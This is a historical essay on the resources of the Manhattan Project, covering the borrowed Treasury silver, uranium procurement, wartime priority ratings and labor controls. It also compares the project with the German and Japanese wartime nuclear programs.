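All but 67 tons of the silver went back to the Treasury after the war. The rest stayed at Y-12 until 1970, in equipment that separated isotopes for medical research. Groves insisted that workers scrub everything that had touched the silver to recover the shavings. Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) puts the final loss at about 0.04 percent, or some six tons.

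Y-12 values the silver loan at $600 million, while other histories put it at about $300 million. The loan was about 429 million troy ounces, and the valuations differ because the government had several ways to price an ounce.

| Price used | Dollars per ounce | Value of 14,700 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Official monetary price | 1.29 | $553 million |
| Government's minimum price for American silver, 1941 | 0.71 | $305 million |
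| Average the government had paid for its spare silver | 0.58 | $248 million |

The last row follows from Time's figure of about $675 million for 40,000 tons. The $600 million figure appears to be the official value, rounded up considerably. The official price of silver was several times the world market price, so $300 million is the more realistic of the two common figures, though it is probably still too high.

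The Manhattan Project borrowed the silver and returned nearly all of it, so neither figure measures what the silver cost the project. It mainly had to pay for shaping, moving and guarding the metal. At the official price, the silver was worth almost twice the $304 million that Y-12 had cost to build by July 1945, and buying it would have raised the whole project's spending by almost 30 percent. A country without a large stock of idle silver would have had to take copper from other war production or choose another method.

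### How much of Oak Ridge was necessary

By a standard thermodynamic calculation, a perfect process could have enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with less than one kilowatt-hour. No practical method comes close to this minimum, but Y-12 used 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours because of the methods available in the 1940s. Later plants needed far less energy than either Y-12 or K-25.

Gaseous diffusion turned out to be the best of Groves's methods for enriching uranium. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, which ran until 1985, could produce more enriched uranium than Y-12 at lower cost, and the Army began to abandon the other plants almost as soon as K-25 worked. In June 1945 builders stopped work on a large group of chemical buildings for Y-12's first stage, because K-25's product was becoming rich enough to skip that stage and the Manhattan District expected it to become unnecessary. S-50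 closed in September 1945, and the first-stage racetracks stopped the same month. By the end of 1946 most of the remaining calutrons were idle too, and more than 20,000 people had lost their jobs.

In hindsight, Y-12 and S-50 were needed largely because nobody knew which method would work. Together they cost about $500 million, over 40 percent of spending at Oak Ridge and about a quarter of the whole project's. Y-12 also accounted for 200 of the 310 megawatts the site could draw. Oak Ridge could have done without most of its calutron operators and all of its borrowed silver if Groves had been able to rely on K-25.

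Without Y-12, though, Groves would have had to wait longer for a uranium bomb. K-25 reached only 23 percent enrichment during the war, and engineers did not conclude until 1946 that the gaseous diffusion plants could safely enrich uranium fully on their own. That suggests a delay of up to a year. This estimate may overstate Y-12's benefit, since Groves had removed K-25's upper stages from the plan partly because Y-12 could do their work. But abandoning Y-12 in early 1944 would have been reckless, because K-25 had no usable barrier and even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it.

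Some of the waste came instead from inexperience and haste. Y-12 lost so much uranium inside its equipment that in January 1945, even after a long recovery effort, only about 10 percent of the uranium-235 fed into the plant was coming out as product. A pilot plant might have revealed the faults in the first racetrack, but building one would have taken time. Groves kept expanding Oak Ridge because many people expected the war with Japan to last until the summer of 1946. In the spring of 1945 he approved another gaseous diffusion plant and a fourth set of second-stage calutrons, too late for either to contribute to the bombs used that August.

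Better knowledge could have removed much of this. A designer who fully understood gaseous diffusion in 1942 could have specified the barrier, skipped the calutrons and ordered an ordinary power station. The project would still have needed a plant on the scale of K-25, with thousands of pumps and stages, and perhaps a larger one if gaseous diffusion alone had to reach weapon grade. Work on K-25's main building began in the autumn of 1943, but the plant did not start enriching uranium until early 1945. The search for a barrier caused part of that delay, but the builders used the time to put up the rest of the plant.

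## How the Manhattan Project obtained uranium, scarce materials and labor

The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford needed uranium from Africa and North America, machinery from hundreds of firms and workers in nearly every trade. Between July 1940 and September 1943, American unemployment fell from about nine million to 780,000, and most factories were busy with war orders, so the project could not get what it needed in time with money alone. It bought much of its uranium from stocks that a mining company had built up before the war. To get machinery and labor, it relied on government powers that gave it priority over other buyers and employers.

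### Where the uranium came from

In 1942 the Army planned to acquire about 1,500 tonnes of uranium oxide. By the end of 1946 it had about 9,100 tonnes. Before the war the main customer for uranium oxide was the ceramics industry, which used about 140 tonnes a year to color tiles and glass. In a little over four years, the Army acquired enough to supply that industry for about 65 years at its prewar rate.

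| Source | Uranium oxide (tonnes, rounded) | Share | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 6,200 | 68.3% | Prewar stocks, then the reopened Shinkolobwe mine |
| Colorado Plateau | 1,200 | 13.2% | Vanadium mills and their waste heaps |
| Canada | 1,000 | 11.1% | Eldorado mine |
| Other | 700 | 7.3% | Various, including material captured in Europe |

Some histories give slightly different shares. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Grand Junction, CO* gives 14 percent for the Colorado Plateau and 86 percent for the Congo and Canada combined. Leaving out the "other" row produces the same shares.

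The best ore from the Shinkolobwe mine contained 65 percent uranium oxide or more, at a time when miners elsewhere considered 0.03 percent good. The mine's owner, the Belgian company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, worked it mainly for radium. By 1937 the company had enough uranium on hand for thirty years of sales, so it closed the mine.

In 1940 Edgar Sengier, the company's director, sent 1,139 tonnes of ore to New York because he feared that Germany would take over the Congo. The ore sat in barrels stamped "Uranium Ore" in a warehouse on Staten Island for more than two years, according to the National Park Service. When Sengier met American officials in March 1942, they were interested only in his cobalt. The State Department did not learn of the bomb project until 1945.

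In July 1942 the scientists in charge of uranium research still saw no immediate need for more than the 60 tons of ore they had ordered from Canada. The next month they learned that a dealer wanted to send 500 tons of Sengier's ore to the Canadian refinery. They realized that they might be getting this ore, which was stored on Staten Island, instead of the ore they were paying to have mined near the Arctic Circle.

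Colonel Nichols and Sengier wrote an eight-sentence agreement on a legal pad in Sengier's New York office on September 18, 1942. The United States bought the Staten Island ore and gained first claim on about 2,700 tonnes more in the Congo. If the Staten Island ore was as rich as Shinkolobwe's best, it contained about 740 tonnes of uranium oxide, half of what the Army then planned to acquire.

The Army improved railroads and airfields in the Congo and built up the port of Matadi to move the rest of the ore. Fast freighters brought about 400 tonnes a month from December 1942 to May 1943. The project lost about 180 tonnes to a German submarine and an accident at sea, but ore still reached the United States faster than the refiners could process it.

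Mining new ore took much longer. In the autumn of 1943, Groves tried to have the Shinkolobwe mine reopened, but Sengier estimated that it would take 18 to 20 months to install equipment, pump out the flooded mine and assemble a workforce. Repairs and pumping cost about $350,000, and diverting electricity from nearby copper mines cost another $200,000. The parties did not sign a contract until September 1944, so the reopened mine can have contributed little, if anything, to the bombs used in August 1945. The Congolese uranium in those bombs came from ore that miners had dug for other reasons by 1937.

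The high grade of the African ore also saved a great deal of work. By 1947 refiners had extracted about 3,500 tonnes of uranium oxide from 27,000 tonnes of it, an average of 13 percent. Getting the same amount from 0.03 percent ore would have required processing almost 12 million tonnes of rock.

### Canada, Colorado and the refiners

Canada's uranium came from the Eldorado mine on Great Bear Lake, where ice stops boats for about nine months of the year. Eldorado closed the mine in June 1940 with five years' stock on hand. The company owned the only refinery of its kind in North America, at Port Hope, Ontario, and charged 60 cents a pound to refine Sengier's ore. According to a history of the company quoted in the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Use of Canadian Uranium*, Eldorado sold six or eight tons of oxide to the American uranium committee as early as May 1941.

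British officials worried that a dealer would corner the market, and in June 1942 they urged Canada to take control of Eldorado. The Canadian government had the company's co-founder, Gilbert LaBine, secretly buy shares for about eighteen months. In January 1944 it announced that it owned the company, and it bought out the remaining shareholders at a price it set.

The Colorado Plateau already had mills that processed vanadium, a metal used to strengthen steel. Their waste contained uranium, and the Army bought the waste heaps from the milling towns, according to the Nuclear Museum. The plateau yielded about 2.6 million pounds of uranium oxide.

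Established chemical companies did much of the refining. Mallinckrodt, in St. Louis, was making a ton of purified oxide a day by July 1942. Linde Air Products, near Buffalo, handled low-grade ore. Turning oxide into metal for the reactors was harder, and industry had little experience with it. A team at Iowa State College developed a better process, which became available in 1943. The uranium supply program cost about $90 million through the end of 1946. Of that, $59 million went to refining and $28 million to raw materials. The raw materials made up a little over 1 percent of the Manhattan Project's total cost.

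The reactors also needed graphite, which slows neutrons and so helps to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account of the project, records that in November 1939 a government committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 to start. Reactors needed graphite with fewer neutron-absorbing impurities than the usual commercial grades, but American companies already made graphite in bulk for industrial furnaces, so the project did not need to create a new industry.

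In June 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust to buy as much of the world's uranium as possible and keep it away from rivals. Groves, its chairman, deposited $37.5 million in a special account exempt from the usual audits, and the Trust contracted for all of Shinkolobwe's output until 1956. This gave the two governments control of the richest known deposit, but not a lasting monopoly, because uranium is fairly common and a rival could mine poorer ore with far more work.

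### How the priority system worked

From January 1942, the War Production Board (WPB) controlled American industry and decided whose orders came first. It required manufacturers to accept any order with a government priority rating and to schedule it by that rating. The Army and Navy Munitions Board assigned the ratings for military projects. The ratings that mattered most to the Manhattan Project ran from AA-3 up through AA-2X and AA-1 to AAA.

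The official history from the Army's Office of the Chief of Military History (1985) lists securing a priority rating, obtaining funds and choosing sites among the first steps toward a weapon. The project's first rating, in late July 1942, was only AA-3, the same as other war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programs such as aircraft, landing craft, rubber and high-octane gasoline, and did not allow them for construction projects. According to the Manhattan District, an ordinary rating also helped hide the project's importance.

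Groves took charge in September 1942 and went to see Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board (WPB). In his memoir, as summarized in bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, Groves says he threatened to recommend abandoning the project if the WPB would not cooperate. A later letter to Nelson from Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, confirms that Nelson agreed that September to give the project the utmost priority.

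On September 26 the Manhattan District gained the authority to assign AAA, the highest rating, to any item it could not otherwise get in time. The WPB normally required a detailed justification for each use of AAA. That would have revealed too much about the project, so the WPB let the District's liaison officer in Washington issue the ratings alone and report each one within 24 hours. No other agency had this authority. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct wartime research, said in a 1965 interview held by the Nuclear Museum that getting the AAA rating was one of the project's turning points.

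| Power | Date granted | What it could command |
|---|---|---|
| AA-3 project rating | July 1942 | The same place in the queue as other war construction |
| AAA for individual items | September 26, 1942 | Precedence over orders with any lower rating |
| AA-2X project rating | March 22, 1943 | A higher place for all the project's orders |
| AA-1 project rating | July 1, 1944 | The highest place below AAA |
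| WPB directives | Case by case | A specific order, even ahead of a fixed production schedule |

The Munitions Board raised the project's rating from AA-3 to AA-1 in steps, as it raised those of other construction projects, so the increases mostly kept the project from falling behind as high ratings became more common. In early 1943 the District wanted $5 million worth of equipment from General Electric and found that 80 percent of the company's orders were already rated AA-1. An AA-3 order would have waited behind all of them, so the District raised its order to AAA.

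A typical purchase went through these steps:

1. A contractor placed an order with the project's ordinary rating.
2. The District's local office asked the manufacturer whether it could deliver on time.
3. If it could not, the local office found out which other orders were in the way and whether another buyer's goods would do. It sent this information to the liaison office in Washington.
4. The liaison office raised the order to AAA or asked the WPB for a directive.
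5. Officers visited the factory to check on progress, and often helped it find workers, parts or transport.

Directives became more important from February 1943, when the WPB began to freeze production schedules for critical goods, because a directive could change a frozen schedule and a rating could not. In May 1944 the District gained an emergency procedure that put an order into the schedule within about 24 hours, even if it conflicted with other programs. By the end of the war the WPB had issued several thousand scheduling and diversion directives for the District, and its steel division had issued about 1,200 of the highest class solely for the District.

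The War Production Board allocated steel, copper and aluminum through a separate system. Agencies forecast their needs every quarter, and the board divided the available supply among them. The Manhattan District's forecasts were often wrong because it was still designing plants while it built them. It asked for emergency allotments, returned surplus metal at the end of the quarter and always got what it needed. When copper was too scarce for Y-12's magnets, the District borrowed silver from the Treasury to use instead.

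The District used its strongest rating, AAA, sparingly. Between October 1942 and March 1946 it issued a little over $77 million worth of AAA certificates, or about 4 percent of the project's cost. Even so, a project that took about 0.4 percent of national output accounted for 41 percent of the value of all AAA certificates from October 1944 to February 1945, compared with 23 percent for the rest of the Army.

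### What other programs gave up

The District took over much of the output of some small but important suppliers. In the summer of 1944 it reserved about 95 percent of the alloy-steel machining capacity of the Duriron Company, a valve maker in Dayton, Ohio. This conflicted with the production of high-octane gasoline, chemicals for heavy ammunition and rayon cord for tires. For about a year, the District also scheduled almost everything produced by Thordarson Electric, a transformer maker in Chicago. More than 100 of the District's orders there were rated AAA, and several of its contractors each told the company that their work was the most important in the war.

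K-25 needed thousands of blowers from an Allis-Chalmers plant near Milwaukee. By July 1944 production was well behind schedule, even with AAA priority ratings and a frozen schedule. After meeting with the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the company, the War Production Board ordered about 300 machinists to move from the company's main works to the blower plant.

Los Alamos wanted seventy machine tools in early 1944, but manufacturers quoted four to six months for delivery. The Manhattan District learned that the Navy was canceling contracts at the Brewster aircraft factory on Long Island. It placed an officer in the factory to stop anyone else from removing the tools, waited with Army trucks and got all seventy. Over the whole project, the District acquired about 4,000 used machine tools and 5,000 new ones. Nearly all of its construction equipment came from other government projects. It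 also took a vital piece of manufacturing equipment that was about to go to the Soviet Union, and replaced it before the Soviets had prepared their shipping instructions.

The District's history names the programs that competed with the District but seldom measures how long those programs had to wait. It acknowledges that the District's contractors expected to get anything they asked for, and that their last-minute orders delayed other important work. The War Production Board and the Army's supply command complained about this constantly. The District responded by screening requests and helping suppliers expand, which sometimes benefited other buyers.

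The project's top priority did not always help, because secrecy kept many officials from knowing about it. During a natural gas shortage in the winter of 1944–45, the WPB ranked factories to decide which would lose their supply first. Several of the District's essential suppliers were ranked wrongly because nobody had told the officials that these factories supplied the District. In January 1944 Patterson complained to Nelson that publicity for landing craft and high-octane gasoline was beginning to slow the bomb project.

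### Recruiting and directing workers

The government had less control over workers than over goods because it never drafted civilians into factories, but it could influence which jobs they heard about. The Manhattan District was the first organization to use manpower priorities, which required the United States Employment Service to send suitable applicants to a particular employer before offering them any other job. The system began as an informal way of finding laborers for Oak Ridge, and the District then used it nationwide for Hanford. James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, extended it to other key industries in September 1943, but the District held the top priority.

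The Manhattan District considered paid recruiters who traveled between employment offices its most effective source of workers. Building unions supplied most of the skilled construction workers. When these methods failed, the District borrowed electricians from their employers for ninety days under the Brown-Patterson plan. For machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission forced employers to release men, even when those employers protested and had urgent war work of their own.

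The government also made it harder for workers to quit. If a worker left while the project still needed him, his employer refused him a "certificate of availability", and he was not supposed to get another job for sixty days. The high turnover at Hanford and Oak Ridge suggests that many workers ignored the rule or accepted the delay.

A draft deferment let a man stay in a civilian job that the government considered essential. The District had its own organization for dealing with the draft, and it changed its deferment policy repeatedly as the national rules changed. It also helped suppliers get deferments. Its representative at Duriron, for example, worked on them for the company's employees. The Army could also assign soldiers to the project, an option no private employer had.

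National wage controls limited how far contractors could compete for workers by paying more, but there were exceptions. At Hanford, the government let DuPont pay plant operators about as much as construction workers, who usually earned more. The District gave scientists some raises that it considered unjustified, because it could not succeed without them. The National Labor Relations Board agreed to postpone action on petitions for union elections because public hearings might have revealed secrets. Oak Ridge's plants did not hold their main union elections until August 1946.

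### Did the project use half of the Army's construction labor and steel?

Byrnes wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on September 11, 1943, that the project was using over half of all Army construction labor and steel. Wellerstein cites these figures from the letter in an article that Veterans Breakfast Club republished. Byrnes was skeptical of the project and was trying to find out more about it, so he had some reason to stress its size.

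The Manhattan Project could not have used half of all American steel, although the wording can suggest that it did. Hanford and Oak Ridge together received about 95,000 railroad carloads over the life of the project. Even at 50 tons of steel per car, that would have been less than 5 million tons. American mills produced almost 90 million tons in 1943 alone.

The claim is more plausible if it means half of the labor and steel in the Army's own construction program. Army construction in the United States had peaked in 1942 and was shrinking as the Army finished its camps and munitions plants, while Hanford and Oak Ridge were growing quickly. But the claim could be true only for the later part of 1943, because most of the work on both sites had yet to begin in January. Even at its peak in 1944, the project employed about 90,000 construction workers, which would be half of the total only if the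 Army's construction force numbered 180,000 or fewer.

In January 1944, by contrast, Patterson wrote to Nelson that the project's needs had not been large enough to interfere seriously with other important programs. He was asking for more help at the time, so he had good reason to play down the burden. His statement and Byrnes's figure can both be roughly true, because Army construction was by then a small part of the war economy. Byrnes's figure is best understood as an estimate of the project's share of a shrinking building program in the autumn of 1943.

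### What the budget leaves out

The Manhattan Project's accounts record what it paid for goods, but not what it would have cost to get them as quickly without government powers. The District paid General Electric for its equipment but did not pay the customers whose orders were delayed to make room, and the AAA rating itself cost nothing. Wage controls lowered the apparent cost further by preventing employers from bidding freely for scarce workers. The Brewster tools were worth $600,000, but they were valuable to Los Alamos mainly because they arrived months earlier than new ones would have.

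A private company or a peacetime government would have had to outbid other buyers, build extra capacity or wait. The Defense Production Act still gives American presidents some power to put government orders first, but the wartime system covered almost the whole economy, and the public largely accepted it.

These powers could only redirect workers and materials that already existed. The WPB could move 300 machinists to make blowers because Allis-Chalmers had already trained and employed them, and Nichols could buy uranium in an afternoon because miners had dug it years before. In a country with few machinists and no rich ore, a AAA rating would have given the project first claim on goods that nobody could supply.

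## The German and Japanese wartime nuclear programs

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had many skilled machinists and, after conquering Belgium in 1940, a large stock of uranium from the Congo. Yet the German program never employed more than a few dozen scientists and ended the war without a working reactor. Japan had less industry to spare and almost no uranium. Neither country came close to building a bomb, but historians still argue about whether Germany lacked the industry for one or gave up before industry became the obstacle.

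### Germany's staff, budget and materials

The Army Ordnance Office took over German fission research when war broke out in September 1939. The physicists called themselves the Uranium Club. That winter Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate from Leipzig, worked out how a reactor could run. In July 1940 his younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported that a reactor would also produce a new element, now called plutonium, that could serve as an explosive, according to the historian Mark Walker in *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005).

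The German program's staff peaked in 1942 at about 70 scientists, only about 40 of whom spent more than half their time on fission. The staff worked at nine institutes, whose directors largely chose their own research. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the program's entire wartime budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. In August 1944 the Manhattan Project spent that much about every 27 hours. The electricity bill for Y-12 alone was nearly $8 million.

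The first American reactors used graphite to slow their neutrons, but the German Army chose heavy water. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and makes up about one part in 6,500 of ordinary water. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) describes how Germany captured the world's largest producer, the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway. The plant made heavy water as a by-product of fertilizer manufacture, at first 10 kilograms a month. The chemist Paul Harteck developed a better process that raised output to 180 kilograms a month, but saboteurs and Allied bombers had ended production by late 1943.

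An American reactor that started up in May 1944 held about 6,300 kilograms of heavy water, which Norsk Hydro would have needed almost three years to make at its best rate. Even that reactor was too weak to produce useful amounts of plutonium. Heavy water was only a backup for the Manhattan Project, but the project's plants in the United States and Canada had made about 30 tonnes by the end of 1945.

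Raw uranium was less of a problem for Germany than refining capacity and heavy water, both of which it could have increased only by building plants. In the summer of 1943 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, released about 1,200 tonnes of uranium for use in ammunition, not far short of the 1,500 tonnes of oxide that the US Army had planned to acquire in 1942. But German refiners produced only about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while X-10, a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, held about 100 tonnes.

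### The decisions of 1942

In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, the German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to help the war effort. Army Ordnance reviewed the uranium work that winter, concluded that it could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed it to a civilian agency, the Reich Research Council.

The German Army had no plan for industrial production to reject, although histories often say it decided against attempting it. Popp and colleagues examined the official report for the review conference of February 1942. Its introduction and conclusion praise plutonium as an explosive, but the technical part, which draws on 140 secret reports, contains no work on producing plutonium or on how a bomb would function.

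The transfer left the scientists at risk of losing their funding and being called up for the front, so they had to win over political leaders. On June 4, 1942, Heisenberg spoke to Speer and senior officers in Berlin. According to Walker, he did not promise a weapon in time for the war but argued that Germany should continue because the Americans were probably working on the same thing. Speer recalled in his memoirs that he asked what the physicists needed, and they requested a few hundred thousand marks and small amounts of metal. He suggested one or two million marks, but they apparently could not use more than they had asked for. He wrote that he gave up on a bomb that autumn because it would have taken all of Germany's production resources and would not have been ready before 1947.

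Speer was writing more than twenty years later and may have misremembered the amounts, though they fit the size of the program's budget. On June 17, less than two weeks after the Berlin meeting, President Roosevelt approved a plan to build production plants. In *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (2025), a review of Walker's book, Reed describes late 1941 to mid-1942 as pivotal for both programs, but in opposite directions.

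| Date | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1942, money | Physicists request a few hundred thousand marks (under $400,000) | Original estimate for 1942–44 is about $148 million |
| Mid-1942, experiments | Leipzig test reactor holds 570 kg of uranium and 140 kg of heavy water | Chicago test reactor holds about 32,000 kg of graphite |
| November 1943 | Officials allot 800,000 marks ($320,000) to develop a heavy water plant | Manhattan Project spends $68 million in one month |
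| March 1945 | Last test reactor fails to sustain a chain reaction | Three large reactors at Hanford are making plutonium |

The German and American test reactors of mid-1942 both produced more neutrons than the scientists fed into them, which was the first sign that a chain reaction would work. Walker therefore considers the two programs comparable until that summer. They were comparable in reactor physics but not in supplies. By December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had over 350 tonnes of graphite and about 42 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, and it achieved the first self-sustaining reaction. The German reactor, in Leipzig, had caught fire and exploded in June, and nobody rebuilt it.

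The last German experiment took place in a cellar at Haigerloch, a small town in southern Germany where scientists had fled from the bombing of Berlin. In early March 1945, they lowered a lattice of uranium cubes into heavy water. According to the South African Military History Society, the reactor contained 1.5 tonnes of uranium, 1.5 tonnes of heavy water and 10 tonnes of graphite as a reflector. It came close to a self-sustaining reaction but did not reach one, even after the team added all its heavy water.

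### Did the physicists hold back?

After the war, several of the scientists said they had not wanted to give Hitler a bomb. Most of the evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British interned ten of them from July 1945 and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. The transcripts, which became public in 1992, are incomplete, and *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) explains that the original German recordings are lost because the staff reused the discs.

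The internees learned about Hiroshima on August 6. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the weapon involved uranium. He argued that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, although Hahn objected that Heisenberg had once told him very little would be enough. They soon discussed why Germany had not built a bomb. In Walker's account of Farm Hall, Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. He probably took that number from the evening's news, since the American announcement gave a peak workforce of 125,000. His remark is therefore poor evidence that he had estimated the size of the job in 1942.

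Weizsäcker then suggested that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn immediately said he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, one of the younger internees, privately called the claim absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. The next day the physicist Max von Laue, who had not worked on uranium, gave his son three reasons why Germany had not built a bomb: it could never have supplied the people and money, nobody expected a bomb soon, and "basically none of us" wanted Hitler to have one.

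Walker thinks the scientists began building a legend together in these conversations. The timing supports him, since the scientists were confident in the value of their research until they heard that the Americans had overtaken them. The journalist Thomas Powers nevertheless argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg had deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler.

Some wartime conduct fits Powers's view. Germany had no large cyclotron, the type of particle accelerator that American scientists used to make the first traces of plutonium. Heisenberg blocked a plan to seize one in Copenhagen, and another physicist, Wolfgang Gentner, kept the Uranium Club away from one in Paris. But they may only have been protecting their foreign colleagues' laboratories. Against Powers's view, Weizsäcker drafted a patent application in 1941 that explained how elements made in a reactor could serve as explosives,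 and Heisenberg advertised explosives "of utterly unimaginable effect" to the officials who controlled his funding. He later said that he had played down the prospects of a bomb for his own safety, because an expensive failure could have had "extremely disagreeable consequences". That motive explains the modest request to Speer even if Heisenberg was not resisting Hitler.

### Did they make a scientific mistake?

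The physicist Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany who worked on the Allied bomb, blamed Germany's failure on errors of judgment. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes his argument that the Germans overestimated the size of a weapon because they never carefully calculated how much material it would need. He also wrote that they rejected graphite because of a mistaken measurement. Recent research cited by Popp and colleagues found that the measurement was correct and that German graphite absorbed too many neutrons because it contained more impurities than the American type. If so, Germany rejected graphite because its supply was less pure, not because of the measurement error most often blamed for its failure.

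The historian Paul Lawrence Rose made the harshest case against Heisenberg in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998). As Walker summarizes it, Rose argued that Heisenberg sympathized with the Nazis and failed only because he was not scientifically competent to do better. Heisenberg's estimate that a bomb would need a ton of uranium-235 seems to support Rose. Y-12's early plan called for 100 grams a day, and at that rate a ton would have taken about 27 years, so anyone who believed the estimate would have thought a uranium bomb hopeless.

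However, Heisenberg gave his colleagues a much better calculation about a week later. He had probably never tried to solve the problem before, since it is hard to see how he could have misunderstood it for six years and then largely solved it in a week. He said at Farm Hall that he had not worked it out because he never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, likewise took Heisenberg's ignorance as a sign that he had not worked on bombs during the war (*The German Uranium Project*, 2000). Heisenberg did know the general routes to a bomb. A talk he gave to officials in February 1942, published as *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (1995), shows that he understood the basics of how to obtain fissile material.

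The missing calculation still mattered, because German officials never received a memorandum like the one Peierls and another refugee, Otto Frisch, wrote in Birmingham in March 1940. Their short memorandum made the case for a uranium bomb. They underestimated the amount of uranium-235 it would need, but their work gave the British government a reason to investigate, and British findings later influenced the Americans. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of such a memorandum the main reason that no German bomb program existed. The German physicists doubted that their country could build the plants, so they did not study the bomb, and without a study nobody could argue for building the plants.

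Walker puts more weight on timing. German leaders expected a short war until late 1941, so they saw no need for powerful new weapons, and afterwards they judged correctly that a bomb would come too late. In his view, whether the scientists tried depends on what counts as trying, since they did not attempt the necessary industrial effort but worked as hard as they could with the resources available. Popp and colleagues dispute that they worked that hard. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by members of the Uranium Club, and Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays.

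The Army reached the right conclusion with little analysis. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start in August 1942 to its first bombs. A German project that started at the same time and went equally well would have finished about three months after Germany surrendered. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany would have had to start by about mid-1940 to have a few plutonium bombs in 1944, and they think success was very unlikely even with that start. In mid-1940 nobody had made any plutonium, and Germany had just defeated France with conventional weapons.

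### The V-2 as a test of German resources

The physicist Max von Laue thought that Germany could never have found the money or the people to build an atomic bomb. Germany's wartime V-2 ballistic missile program casts doubt on that, because it cost about 2 billion marks, roughly 200 times the budget of the uranium program.

At the 1940 exchange rate, 2 billion marks was $800 million. The American economy was about 2.3 times the size of Germany's that year, so an equivalent burden on the United States would have been about $1.8 billion, almost the cost of the Manhattan Project. The burden on Germany was probably heavier than this comparison suggests, because the American economy grew much faster during the war.

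The V-2 program also used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and other forced laborers, more than Hanford's peak construction force of 43,800. Many of them worked in the Mittelwerk, an underground factory that used prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora camp. Popp and colleagues report that the factory produced more than 600 rockets a month and that about 20,000 of the workers died. We Are The Mighty's *V-2 rocket weapon killed more of its builders than its targets*, a popular article, also counts about 20,000 deaths at Dora but attributes only half to the rocket. Even the lower figure probably exceeds the number of people killed by V-2 strikes. Michael Neufeld, in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* (2020), describes similar use of camp labor for other advanced German weapons, whose reputations he considers overblown.

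The V-2 was a poor use of these resources. Each rocket took at least as much skilled labor and material as a modern fighter, according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books. At peak V-2 output, Germany was giving up the equivalent of 600 fighters a month, although by then it was shorter of fuel and trained pilots than of aircraft. The rockets were too inaccurate to hit military targets reliably and did not change the course of the war.

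A version of the Manhattan Project without uranium enrichment would have cost roughly $700 million, or 1.75 billion marks, slightly less than the V-2. Oak Ridge alone would have cost 3 billion marks. Popp and colleagues call that three times the cost of the V-2, but at their own exchange rate it would have been one and a half times. Oak Ridge's electricity demand would not have been prohibitive either. At its peak rate, the site would have used a little under 3 percent of the 85 billion kilowatt-hours that Germany generated in 1943.

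Money and electricity therefore do not explain why Germany never tried. But the V-2 program is an imperfect guide to a bomb's other requirements. German engineers had worked on large rockets since the 1930s and improved them step by step, while the Uranium Club had no working reactor to copy. Guards could force prisoners to dig tunnels and assemble parts, but a plutonium plant also needed thousands of experienced pipefitters, electricians and chemical operators. Allied bombers could also reach all of Germany. The V-2 factory was safe underground, and Popp and colleagues expect that reactors and chemical plants would have had to be built in caverns too.

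### Japan's Army and Navy projects

Japan was better equipped than Germany for early nuclear research in that it had two working cyclotrons in 1939, while Germany had none. The Japanese Army and Navy each sponsored work on a bomb, mostly without cooperating.

Yoshio Nishina led the Army's project, Ni-Go, at the RIKEN institute in Tokyo. In 1940 he had told an Army general about the possibility of a bomb, and the Army formally began to investigate in April 1941. His laboratory had more than 100 researchers, though most of them were not working on a bomb. Ni-Go tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, the method later used at S-50. S-50 had 2,142 columns, while Nishina's group had one small apparatus and too little uranium hexafluoride to run it properly.

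By early 1945 the group had collected a little material, but tests with a cyclotron indicated that it was not uranium-235. American bombers set fire to the building that spring and destroyed the apparatus. Nishina seems not to have expected a bomb before the end of the war. He had included his large cyclotron in the project so that he could keep working on it, and the project's military status kept his researchers out of the armed forces.

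The Navy's F-Go project began in 1943 at Kyoto Imperial University under the physicist Bunsaku Arakatsu. His team planned to enrich uranium with a centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates isotopes by weight, but had finished only the design when Japan surrendered. The team also obtained about 20 grams of heavy water a month from fertilizer plants, 1/9,000 of Norsk Hydro's best rate. The leaders of F-Go met the Army's representatives only once, on July 21, 1945, five days after the first American nuclear test.

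Japan's Army and Navy projects both depended on uranium that the country did not have. The two services searched for ore in Fukushima, Korea, China and Burma but did not find enough. In April 1945 Germany sent Japan 560 kilograms of uranium oxide by submarine, but the crew surrendered to the Americans after Germany's defeat. The cargo was about one sixteen-thousandth of what the Manhattan Project acquired by the end of 1946. In 1946 an American newspaper, relying on one anonymous officer, reported that Japan had tested an atomic bomb near Hungnam, in Korea, but Japan had no plant that could have made the fissile material.

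### The estimate of Japan's electricity and copper

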